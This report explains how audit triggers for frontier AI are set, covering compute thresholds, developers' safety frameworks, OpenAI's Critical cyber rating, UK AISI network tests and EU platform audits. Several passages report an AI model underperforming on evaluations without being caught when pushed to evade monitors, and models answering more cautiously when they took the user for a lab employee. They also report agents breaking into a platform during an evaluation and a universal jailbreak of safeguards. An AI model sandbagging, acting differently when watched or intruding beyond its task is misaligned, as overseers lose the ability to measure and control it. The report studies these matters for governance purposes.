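# Independent Audits of AI Models Triggered by Capability Thresholds: How the Triggers Are Set, Revised and Reconciled with Trade Secrets

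## What an audit trigger is and what it can be based on

An audit trigger is a condition that obliges the developer of an AI model to undergo outside review. It may be a property of the model, such as the amount of computing used to train it, a property of the company, such as its revenue, or an event, such as a serious accident. Legislators in the United States and the European Union have begun to put such conditions into law, and several developers have adopted them in their own policies. Most of these rules target frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, because a model that can write software and answer questions about biology may also help someone attack a computer network or make a pathogen. The best-known laws and bills first impose the duty based on computing power and company size, and capability becomes a factor later, often as measured by the developer.

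### Few reviewers, costly reviews

Outside review is expensive and few people can do it, so there has to be a rule for who is reviewed, when, and how deeply. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the specialised workforce for assessing the safety of frontier AI is a few hundred full-time staff. METR, a well-known non-profit evaluator, had 21 to 50 of them, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had more than 100 technical staff. In 2025, amendments to a California bill delayed an audit requirement until 2030 to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The shortage may be worse than the headcount suggests, because each audit may need many kinds of expert. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician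 who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team.

Besides fees, a review takes up the developer's staff time. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, include the time managers spend negotiating terms, employees spend in interviews and lawyers spend overseeing what information is shared. Some of these costs stay the same however narrow the review, so they burden small firms most. Reviewers can also leak or lose the information they see.

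The resources a deeper audit needs depend on what the auditor is looking for. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their size, their access to a model's internals and the number of queries they could make. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than access to internals in estimating the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Access to internals was decisive, however, in catching a developer who passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. Both experiments used small, purpose-built models, so the exact trade-offs may not hold for a frontier model. France's evaluation institute, in advice that the UK AISI has summarised, tells evaluators with little time, computing power, access or expertise to settle first which tests bear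 on a decision.

### Three kinds of review

"Outside review" covers three activities, and a rule that asks for one of them does not obtain the others.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, testers might ask a model about the laboratory steps where someone trying to make a biological weapon is most likely to get stuck, and count the correct answers.

A compliance audit is an outside check of whether a developer follows its own safety framework, its written rules for assessing and reducing severe risks. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that two employees will keep each model's safety case (the written argument that the model is safe enough) up to date after release. The auditor asks who they are and looks for evidence that they do the work.

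An adequacy assessment is an outside judgement of whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. For the same promise, the assessors would ask whether two people could notice a dangerous failure in time and what they could do about it. A developer with a weak framework can pass a compliance audit every year and still fail an adequacy assessment.

Compliance is easier to check, but only if the framework contains definite commitments. Homewood and colleagues warn that an audit becomes a box-ticking exercise when commitments are vague enough to fit almost any behaviour. Brundage and colleagues want an audit to go further, both confirming the developer's claims and judging its systems and practices against outside standards. They propose a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence the result deserves.

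### Who can review, and what independence requires

The reviewer may be a private firm, a non-profit evaluator or a government institute. The large accounting companies have long experience of compliance work and of protecting clients' secrets, but Homewood and colleagues rate their knowledge of frontier AI as low. Specialist evaluators such as METR have deep technical knowledge but no record of compliance reviews, so the obvious remedy is to hire one of each. Government institutes such as the British AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test models and have found safety problems before release that developers then fixed. NAAIMES (2026), the network through which nine national governments and the European Union coordinate such work, nonetheless describes outside evaluators as "crucial to supporting trusted adoption of advanced AI".

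These reviewers can work under quite different arrangements. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, lists proposals for several: private assessors called independent verification organizations (IVOs), which in some schemes hold a government licence; a single testing body; government approval before release; and embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer's premises and systems. The Center cautions that a badly built system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

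Much of that danger lies in the relationship between the reviewer and the company. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, lists the minimum requirements for independence. No frontier company may own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment may depend on the findings. The evaluator must keep editorial control and disclose its conflicts of interest. It must also be protected from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding, and have access comparable to that of the company's highly privileged staff.

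The letter leaves room for the company under review to pay auditors an ordinary fee, but opinion on such fees is less settled. Brundage and colleagues see a serious risk of "rubber stamping" when auditors compete for contracts awarded by the companies they audit. They mention insurers, regulators or an industry levy as other possible sources of money, but recommend none of these yet because there is too little evidence about how well they work. Auditors may also grow too close to the company's staff. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that giving auditors a desk among the staff was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Outsiders who make only occasional visits avoid that problem but see less. Distance from the company doesn't satisfy everyone either. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports that some evaluators have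 been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in the dangers of AI.

### Seven bases for a trigger

A rule can draw its line in at least seven ways.

| Basis of the trigger | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | It measures how many arithmetic operations went into training the model. | It misses gains from better methods, and from extra computing while the model is in use. |
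| Measured capability | It measures how well the model performs on tests of a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks. | It misses abilities that the testers failed to bring out or did not think to test. |
| Company size | It measures the developer's revenue, or its spending on research or computing. | It misses a small firm with a dangerous model. |
| Number of users | It measures how many people a failure could reach directly. | It misses models that a developer runs only in-house, and harm that takes a single malicious user. |
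| An incident | It measures harm, or a near miss, that has already occurred. | It misses dangers that have not yet shown themselves and incidents that nobody reports. |
| A substantial change to the model | It measures how far the current model has moved from the one that reviewers examined. | It misses new uses of an unchanged model, and may miss a long run of small updates. |
| The calendar | It measures the time since the last review. | It misses whatever happens between two reviews. |

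Compute, capability, company size and user numbers mainly determine who falls under a rule, while incidents, changes and the calendar mainly determine when a review takes place. A workable rule usually needs at least one criterion from each group. For example, yearly audits, which Illinois was the first US state to require, still need a definition of which companies must have them.

Audit timing matters more for AI than for a product that doesn't change after inspection, because developers retrain models after release, connect them to new tools and change how several copies work together. Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose combining periodic reviews of what changes slowly, such as management and safety culture, with reviews after major releases or serious incidents and automated monitoring in between. A review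 triggered by an event or a new finding is called an out-of-cycle assessment. Anyone writing a rule that requires such assessments must also define which changes are substantial, because there would soon be too few auditors if every small update required a new audit.

Any of these thresholds will subject some harmless models or companies to unnecessary audits and miss some dangerous ones. LawAI, a legal research institute, suggests judging a definition by whether it tracks risk, resists circumvention, is clear and can adapt. These aims conflict. For example, revenue is easy to verify but a poor indicator of danger, while capability is a better indicator but harder to measure.

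### Training compute, 10^25 and 10^26

Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model handles its training data well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. For example, 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as large.

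Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give an example that brings these numbers within reach. An Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI training a few years ago, can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one chip at full speed performs

312 × 10^12 × 604,800 ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 operations a week.

At that rate, a total of 10^25 would occupy about 1,000 chips for a year, and 10^26 about 10,000. Real training runs need more chip time because chips rarely reach their rated speed, though newer chips need less. The threshold applies to the total rather than the speed, so a slow cluster can also reach it if it runs for long enough.

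Regulators chose training compute because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, and because a developer can estimate the total before training starts. Heim and Koessler recommend using it only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, and using other measures to decide which safeguards a model needs.

How to count the computing used to train a model is also open to dispute. Training begins with pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict text by processing a very large amount of it, and continues with post-training, which shapes the model's behaviour and improves particular skills. In 2024 Heim and Koessler proposed counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, cited industry estimates that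 post-training took 10 to 20% of the total, and expected the share to rise. They also asked whether a developer should count the computing used to produce artificial training data, or count repeated work twice when a run fails and restarts from an earlier point. Developers who answer these questions differently could report different totals for the same work.

A larger difficulty arose in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers and does better on many tasks when given more computing time. This computing happens after training, so a threshold based on training compute does not cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that the smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below 10^26, yet it outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. They would rather regulate companies that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research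 or computing.

### Raw capability and the risk that remains

A trigger that refers directly to danger can be based on either raw capability or remaining risk. Raw capability is what a model can do without safeguards. Remaining risk is the likelihood and severity of harm once safeguards are in place, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use and protecting its weights from theft. For example, if a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, the developer can make it less likely that a novice gets this help by training the model to refuse and banning users who try to get round the refusals. The model may still be able to help anyone who steals the weights or finds a way past the refusals.

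Developers commonly assess a model's capabilities before its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, describes two stages in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The first tests whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which further duties begin. If it has, the developer applies safeguards, and the second stage assesses whether they work and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outside reviewers can take part in either stage, for instance by repeating the capability tests or trying to break the safeguards.

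Other industries often regulate risk directly. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compare this approach with the practice of AI companies. They consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the only basis for a decision, and they recommend using a stated limit on risk to help choose capability thresholds, then relying mainly on those thresholds.

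If a model's capabilities trigger the audit, even a developer with excellent safeguards must admit an auditor, who can then check them. If the trigger is instead the risk remaining after safeguards, that developer avoids an unnecessary audit, but somebody must judge the safeguards before the auditor arrives. If developers make that judgement themselves, an overconfident one will miss the audit that might have corrected its mistake.

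Capability is also hard to establish. Testers have to work to bring out a model's full ability, which is called elicitation, and weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. A tester who takes a model's refusals at face value may mistake a safeguard for a lack of ability. A model's answers may also depend on who is asking. Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, found that frontier models gave somewhat more cautious answers when they took the user for an AI lab employee, although the effects were small on average.

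### Four questions for every rule

An audit trigger may combine several of the seven bases, and a rule presented as using one basis may in practice depend on another. For example, a law about dangerous models may apply only to companies above a certain revenue.

Triggers differ in who can tell that a threshold has been crossed. Revenue appears in a company's accounts, and a cloud provider can help confirm how much computing a customer used. Capability has to be tested, and if the developer chooses the tests, runs them and interprets the scores, it has a large say in whether it will be audited.

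An audit's usefulness depends on what the auditor may see and publish. An auditor who can only send questions to a finished model can't check how the company protects its weights or makes its decisions, and a report that stays with the company's board is of little use to anyone outside the company.

Brundage and colleagues argue that any threshold in a binding rule must be open to revision, because a measure that works today may work badly in a year. A legislature, an agency or the developer itself may have the power to revise it, and they differ in how quickly they can act and in what they stand to gain.

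## Company safety frameworks: capability thresholds that developers set for themselves

A developer that adopts a safety framework writes the capability threshold, runs the tests, decides whether a model has crossed it, and can change the wording afterwards. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December, and twelve companies had one by the end of 2025. Lawmakers have since built on these documents. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, lists the frontier AI laws of California, New York and the European Union among those that drew on them. The Illinois audit law and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, also rely on these frameworks.

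These frameworks are based primarily on capability rather than computing power or revenue. OpenAI maintains two. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* was written to comply with Californian and European law and covers the models that those laws define by compute thresholds. Its older *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's own approach to severe risks and does not depend on those thresholds.

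### How a threshold is written

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, sets four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems with enough access and autonomy to sabotage important work, and one concerns AI that automates research. Only the research threshold can require Anthropic to bring in an outside reviewer.

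A model crosses Anthropic's research threshold if it can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. For now, Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research. It will declare the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. It will also do so if AI progress has doubled in speed, or soon will, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason.

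Progress counts as having doubled in speed when one year brings as much improvement as two normal years. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing as the year before and make their methods three times as efficient. Together these give a 9-fold improvement, and two such years give an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Doubling the speed of progress therefore means an 81-fold gain in one year, while an 18-fold gain would be only about 1.3 times the normal pace. Anthropic compares the rate it observes with the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest rate it has observed over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. There is no agreed unit for overall capability, so both comparisons require judgement, and Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

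For models at this level, Anthropic plans to log and analyse all its critical AI development work, test its models' behaviour systematically, and pursue ambitious research on security against the best-resourced attackers. A full outside review is compulsory only if the company has also removed so much from its public risk report that a reader could not judge the conclusions. Anthropic's own officers and governing bodies decide whether it has. The reviewer then sees a nearly complete version of the report, and Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days on whether the information is sufficient and the reasoning sound. This amounts to an adequacy assessment, though Anthropic does not call it one. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps govern the company, can also ask for an outside review at any time.

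The same Anthropic policy calls for strong safeguards on a model that could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, but reaching that threshold does not trigger a mandatory outside review. Anthropic also commissions an audit of compliance with its main procedures about once a year, regardless of what its models can do. This audit is the only review certain to happen, even though the framework is organised around capability.

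OpenAI's threshold for dangerous hacking ability is more concrete. Its *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a Critical model needs such safeguards even during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classifies a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and develop, without human help, working zero-day exploits of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit uses a software flaw that the software's maintainers do not yet know about. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

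To decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, OpenAI first runs automated tests, which can help rule out a crossing. If the model scores too high to rule one out, the company considers further evidence, such as attempts by human experts to draw out the capability, and makes what it calls "a holistic judgment" rather than relying on a single score. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends the safeguards. OpenAI consults outside experts "where appropriate", so outside review is optional.

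Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In September 2025 the company added one for harmful manipulation. It covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, which would likely cause severe harm.

### How the thresholds have changed

Anthropic publishes each revision of its framework with the reasons for it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes that company's main revision, made in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported what the revision loosened.

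| Date | Company | Main changes | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | It replaced fixed tests with a written case that a model is far enough from a threshold. It lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. | Fixed tests went out of date, and the short interval rushed the testers. |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | It added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes of moderate means. It dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance. | Capabilities do not group naturally into levels. |
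| April 2025 | OpenAI | It moved the risk of manipulation out of the framework and into its terms of service. It allowed the release of high-risk models with suitable safeguards. | Safety increasingly depends on real-world safeguards. |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | It no longer required its security to stop sophisticated insiders. | The main danger came from many users getting past the safeguards, and not from theft. |
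| February 2026 | Anthropic | It stopped promising to keep its own risks acceptable whatever its rivals did. It introduced regular risk reports and outside reviews of them. | A careful developer that paused alone might leave the lead to careless ones. |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | It clarified what a doubling of progress means, and let the Trust ask for outside reviews. | Readers had found the wording on doubling ambiguous. |
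| May 2026 | Anthropic | It rewrote the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. | The new wording follows the feared scenario more closely. |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | It ruled that AI which merely offsets a slowdown elsewhere does not cross the research threshold. | In that case the trend would probably continue, not accelerate. |

Some revisions have strengthened the frameworks and others have weakened them. Anthropic added thresholds and gave its trustees a say over outside review, but it also gave up its strongest promise. According to GovAI, the first version committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic now promises to delay only in certain situations, for example when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparably capable model. OpenAI made a similar allowance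 for competition in April 2025. According to Fortune, the company would consider releasing even a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. It had previously said it would release nothing above medium risk.

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed that it had completed one round of tests three days late. Some tests had also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and extended the testing interval to six months so that its staff would have time to test well. The explanation is plausible, since a hurried test with weak elicitation can be worse than a late one. But Anthropic itself judged how much its breach mattered and wrote the new rule, which can make it hard to tell whether the change was justified or just convenient.

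The July 2026 change raises the same difficulty with the research threshold. If progress from other sources fell by half and AI tools made up the whole loss, overall progress would be steady but twice as fast as it would be without the tools. Anthropic decided that this does not count as crossing the threshold, because it wants the threshold to mark the point where AI starts to improve itself at an accelerating rate. The distinction is reasonable, but it also rules out a reading under which Anthropic might have had to declare a crossing and perhaps admit an outside reviewer.

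### Acting without proof of a crossing

A developer can treat a threshold as crossed when it has evidence that a model is dangerous, or as soon as it lacks good evidence that the model is not. Both companies have taken the second approach. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It also regards the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and prompts may later bring out more.

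Anthropic had this problem with an earlier version of its research threshold. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling out a crossing with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. If the model had crossed, Anthropic would have had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic wrote a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, as it had promised to do for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Under that promise, the report depended on a comparison with a known model, which is easier to make than an uncertain measurement.

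This approach protects against weak tests, but the developer still decides when its doubts are strong enough.

### OpenAI declares a model Critical

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By early August, OpenAI was preparing a different and stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, it reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in its framework. It had concluded this the night before, based on tests from the previous few days. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It also promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations on testing.

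OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the monitoring takes computing equal to roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models. Staff have 30 minutes to show that a serious alert is false; otherwise, they are expected to stop the activity. Partly because of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. The company said it needed a broader approach than its current framework and would revise the framework.

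On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, having previously said only that it could not rule this out. Astra had achieved a perfect score on a public test of exploit development. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both.

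Outside evidence from the time is consistent with a large gain in ability, but test scores correspond only loosely to the threshold's wording. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges in one of its test suites, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the hardest group, called Elite. The threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, and no test score can determine how many that is.

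OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. The Critical rating allowed release once OpenAI considered its safeguards sufficient, which it did. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a technical report on the model, describes further safeguards within the company, including alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it.

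OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could underperform on evaluations without being caught, although OpenAI found it less likely overall than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions. If a model can hide an ability when told to, a low score is weaker evidence that the ability is missing. This makes it harder for both the developer and outside evaluators to rule out that the model has crossed a capability threshold.

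### The British institute's test

The UK AISI published its own test of the Critical rating on 1 December 2026. It tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it has built. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier test networks had contained a weak point for models to find, but the builders of this one deliberately left no way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

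Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results and the cost of running the models:

| Model | Runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. All twelve runs on this network succeeded, which is unlikely to be luck. A model with a 78% success rate would succeed twelve times in a row only about 5% of the time. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as Critical.

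AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) states that the results therefore measure raw capability, not the risk that remains in public use. The models also faced no active defenders during the runs, and a setup error gave them more initial access than AISI intended. Zero Energy is one simulated network, whereas OpenAI's first condition refers to many real systems. The result fits better with the other condition, an attack on a well-defended target by a model given only a general goal.

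The timing limits how well the test could serve as a check on OpenAI. AISI examined a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model about a week later, already rated Critical. For GPT-6 Astra, the published confirmation came almost three months after release and supported a decision OpenAI had already made. The National Cyber Security Centre responded by advising organisations, as potential victims, to reassess their resilience immediately, but this advice imposed no requirements on OpenAI.

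The result was also a setback for the people who build tests. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". Once a model always passes a test, evaluators can still use it to confirm that a later model is dangerous, but not to measure how much more dangerous that model is.

### What twelve frameworks commit companies to

OpenAI rated its own model as more dangerous than any before it and accepted delays as a result. The frameworks probably would not make a less willing company do the same. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives each company a score, supporting quotations and suggestions on every criterion.

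Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means that much of the gap is not due to unsolved technical problems. The largest gap was in governance, where companies could copy established practice from other industries. Seven of the twelve companies scored nothing for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was zero. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, because the companies attached no measurable conditions to words such as "severe" and "acceptable".

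The scores measure whether a company has made a written commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company does more or less than it promised. The study also predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework. Even so, most of the companies use wording such as "may consider" for major steps like a pause, which leaves little for a compliance audit to check. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may serve better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account. They note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. Such fines could encourage companies to make vaguer commitments.

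### Speed, expertise and the developer's own interest

Companies defend voluntary thresholds on grounds of expertise and speed. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, argues that a developer's own teams know their systems best, that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that no technical standards exist to make different assessors' results comparable. It concludes that outsiders can complement internal work but not replace it. The Forum says they can confirm the developer's tests by repeating them or examining the reasoning, probe the model with their own methods, or supply skills the developer lacks.

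Outsiders who repeat a test may find scoring errors or discover that a slightly different prompt changes the result. The Forum considers this especially helpful for a model that falls just below a threshold, and thinks a limited check may be enough for one far below it. In a voluntary system, however, the developer's own measurement determines how far below the threshold the model is judged to be, and therefore how closely anyone else examines it.

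Developers can change their own safety rules faster than most legislatures could, which is a strong argument for letting them set those rules. OpenAI changed its security controls within days of seeing worrying results, and Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. But outsiders can't rely much on a rule that the developer can rewrite in a few weeks.

Expertise does not remove the conflict of interest either. Transformer's commentary *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that when AISI tested the safeguards of an earlier OpenAI model, its experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way of getting past the safeguards that works across many requests. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this, but AISI could not properly check the final version. Transformer objected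 that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

Anthropic accepts much of this objection. Its policy states that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case that their models are safe, and whether that case is good enough. The company calls its current outside reviews an experiment because no established organisations or procedures exist for them.

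### Anthropic declines a British test

In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Five months later, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined, without giving a reason, to submit its latest model to AISI. The news led to fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models in future.

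The same day, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed the cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI, so it was not rejecting all outside scrutiny. That institute may be well qualified, and a developer might have sound reasons to prefer one evaluator to another. But Anthropic had chosen its own reviewer, and a government institute that had tested its models before had no power to require access.

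The refusal did not violate the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy requires a full outside review only if the public report on a model is heavily redacted and Anthropic itself has judged that the model has crossed the research threshold. Anthropic can choose the reviewer with the trustees' approval, and the policy gives government institutes no right to test anything. The Zero Energy results, which AISI published in December, covered three models, all from OpenAI. AISI said it expected to test other developers' models in future, but for now it can do so only if those developers consent.

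## Two audit laws with a longer record: large online platforms and hiring software

Two laws outside frontier AI have required yearly independent audits for long enough to show results. One covers the largest online platforms in the European Union, and the other covers software that helps employers in New York City decide whom to hire or promote. The European law applies above a fixed number of users, and a public authority decides which platforms have reached it. The city's law applies when software has enough influence over these decisions, and employers largely judge that for themselves.

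### A line at 45 million users

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, regulates online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Its heaviest duties, including the audit, apply to services that average at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU, about a tenth of its population.

A service that reaches 45 million users takes on these duties only after the European Commission, the EU's executive, designates it as a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission usually starts from the user numbers the company reports, but it may demand more data or use any other information it has. It can designate a service even if the company reports nothing. The duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company. The Commission must lift the designation once the service has stayed below 45 million users for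 a full year.

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) counts 22 platforms and two search engines designated by December 2025. The Commission ended the designation of Stripchat, a pornographic site, in 2025 and added WhatsApp in January 2026.

The law also includes a formula for revising the threshold. If the EU's population changes by at least 5% from its 2020 level, the Commission must reset the threshold to a tenth of the new population, rounded to the nearest million. For example, if the population grew from 450 million to 473 million, an increase of 5.1%, the threshold would become 47 million users. After that, the Commission measures further changes from the new population figure.

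This formula is quick to apply and leaves little to argue about, but it only keeps the threshold at a tenth of the population. It can't show whether a tenth is the right share, or whether smaller services have become more dangerous. The Commission reviewed the number itself in November 2025 and found it still suitable, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. Compact is a magazine of the accounting firm KPMG, which carries out some of these audits.

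### What the auditors check

Each designated service must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the DSA, such as the duty to offer users a feed that is not based on profiling. The company must answer the auditor's questions and give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises.

This is mainly a compliance audit, but for some duties the auditor must also judge whether the company has done enough. Companies must assess the risks their services create for society, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them.

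The audit also covers voluntary commitments. Signing the EU's code of conduct on hate speech is optional, but the auditor checks whether platforms that sign it keep its commitments. Seven platforms had signed by the 2025 round. Compact reports that five of them included the results in their audit reports, TikTok had not yet done so, and X did not report on individual commitments. The platforms all sign the same text, whereas each AI developer writes its own safety framework.

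The European Parliament and Council set three main conditions for the auditor's independence:

- The firm may not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must not do so in the 12 months after it.
- The firm may not audit the same company under the DSA for more than ten years in a row.
- The fee may not depend on the result.

The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is fully positive, the auditor must also recommend specific improvements and a timetable. The company then has one month to set out what it will do. It may reject a recommendation, but must give its reasons and describe any other steps it has taken.

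The company must publish the audit report and its response within three months of receiving the report. It may first remove confidential information and anything that could weaken its security, endanger the public or harm users. The Commission and the national regulator still receive the full version, with an explanation of what the company removed. When AI companies redact their reports, regulators do not always see the full version.

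The DSA also requires a company to carry out a new risk assessment before it introduces a feature likely to have a critical effect on the risks it must assess. The company does this assessment itself, and the new feature does not change the schedule of the outside audit.

### Two rounds of audits

Companies published the first round of audit reports in late 2024 and the second in late 2025. Compact gives the share of each opinion across all the individual obligations that auditors examined:

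| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services in the round | 19 | 23 |
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions look much worse, because a service can meet most of its obligations and still get a negative opinion. In 2024, every report except Wikipedia's contained at least one negative conclusion. In 2025, 19 services received a negative overall opinion, Snapchat a positive one with comments, and only Stripchat a fully positive one. Temu and XNXX had not published their reports with the rest.

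These results bear on the worry that auditors will go easy on the companies that pay them. Before the first round, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics' *A diverse auditing ecosystem is needed to uncover algorithmic risks* asked "who will audit the auditors?" The 19 negative opinions in a single round show that auditors did not approve everything. But a negative opinion matters little to a company if it rests on a few minor failings, so the number of negative opinions is weak evidence that the audits were thorough. The drop in negative findings from 11% to 6% is also hard to interpret, because companies may have improved, auditors may have become more lenient, and four services were new to the second round.

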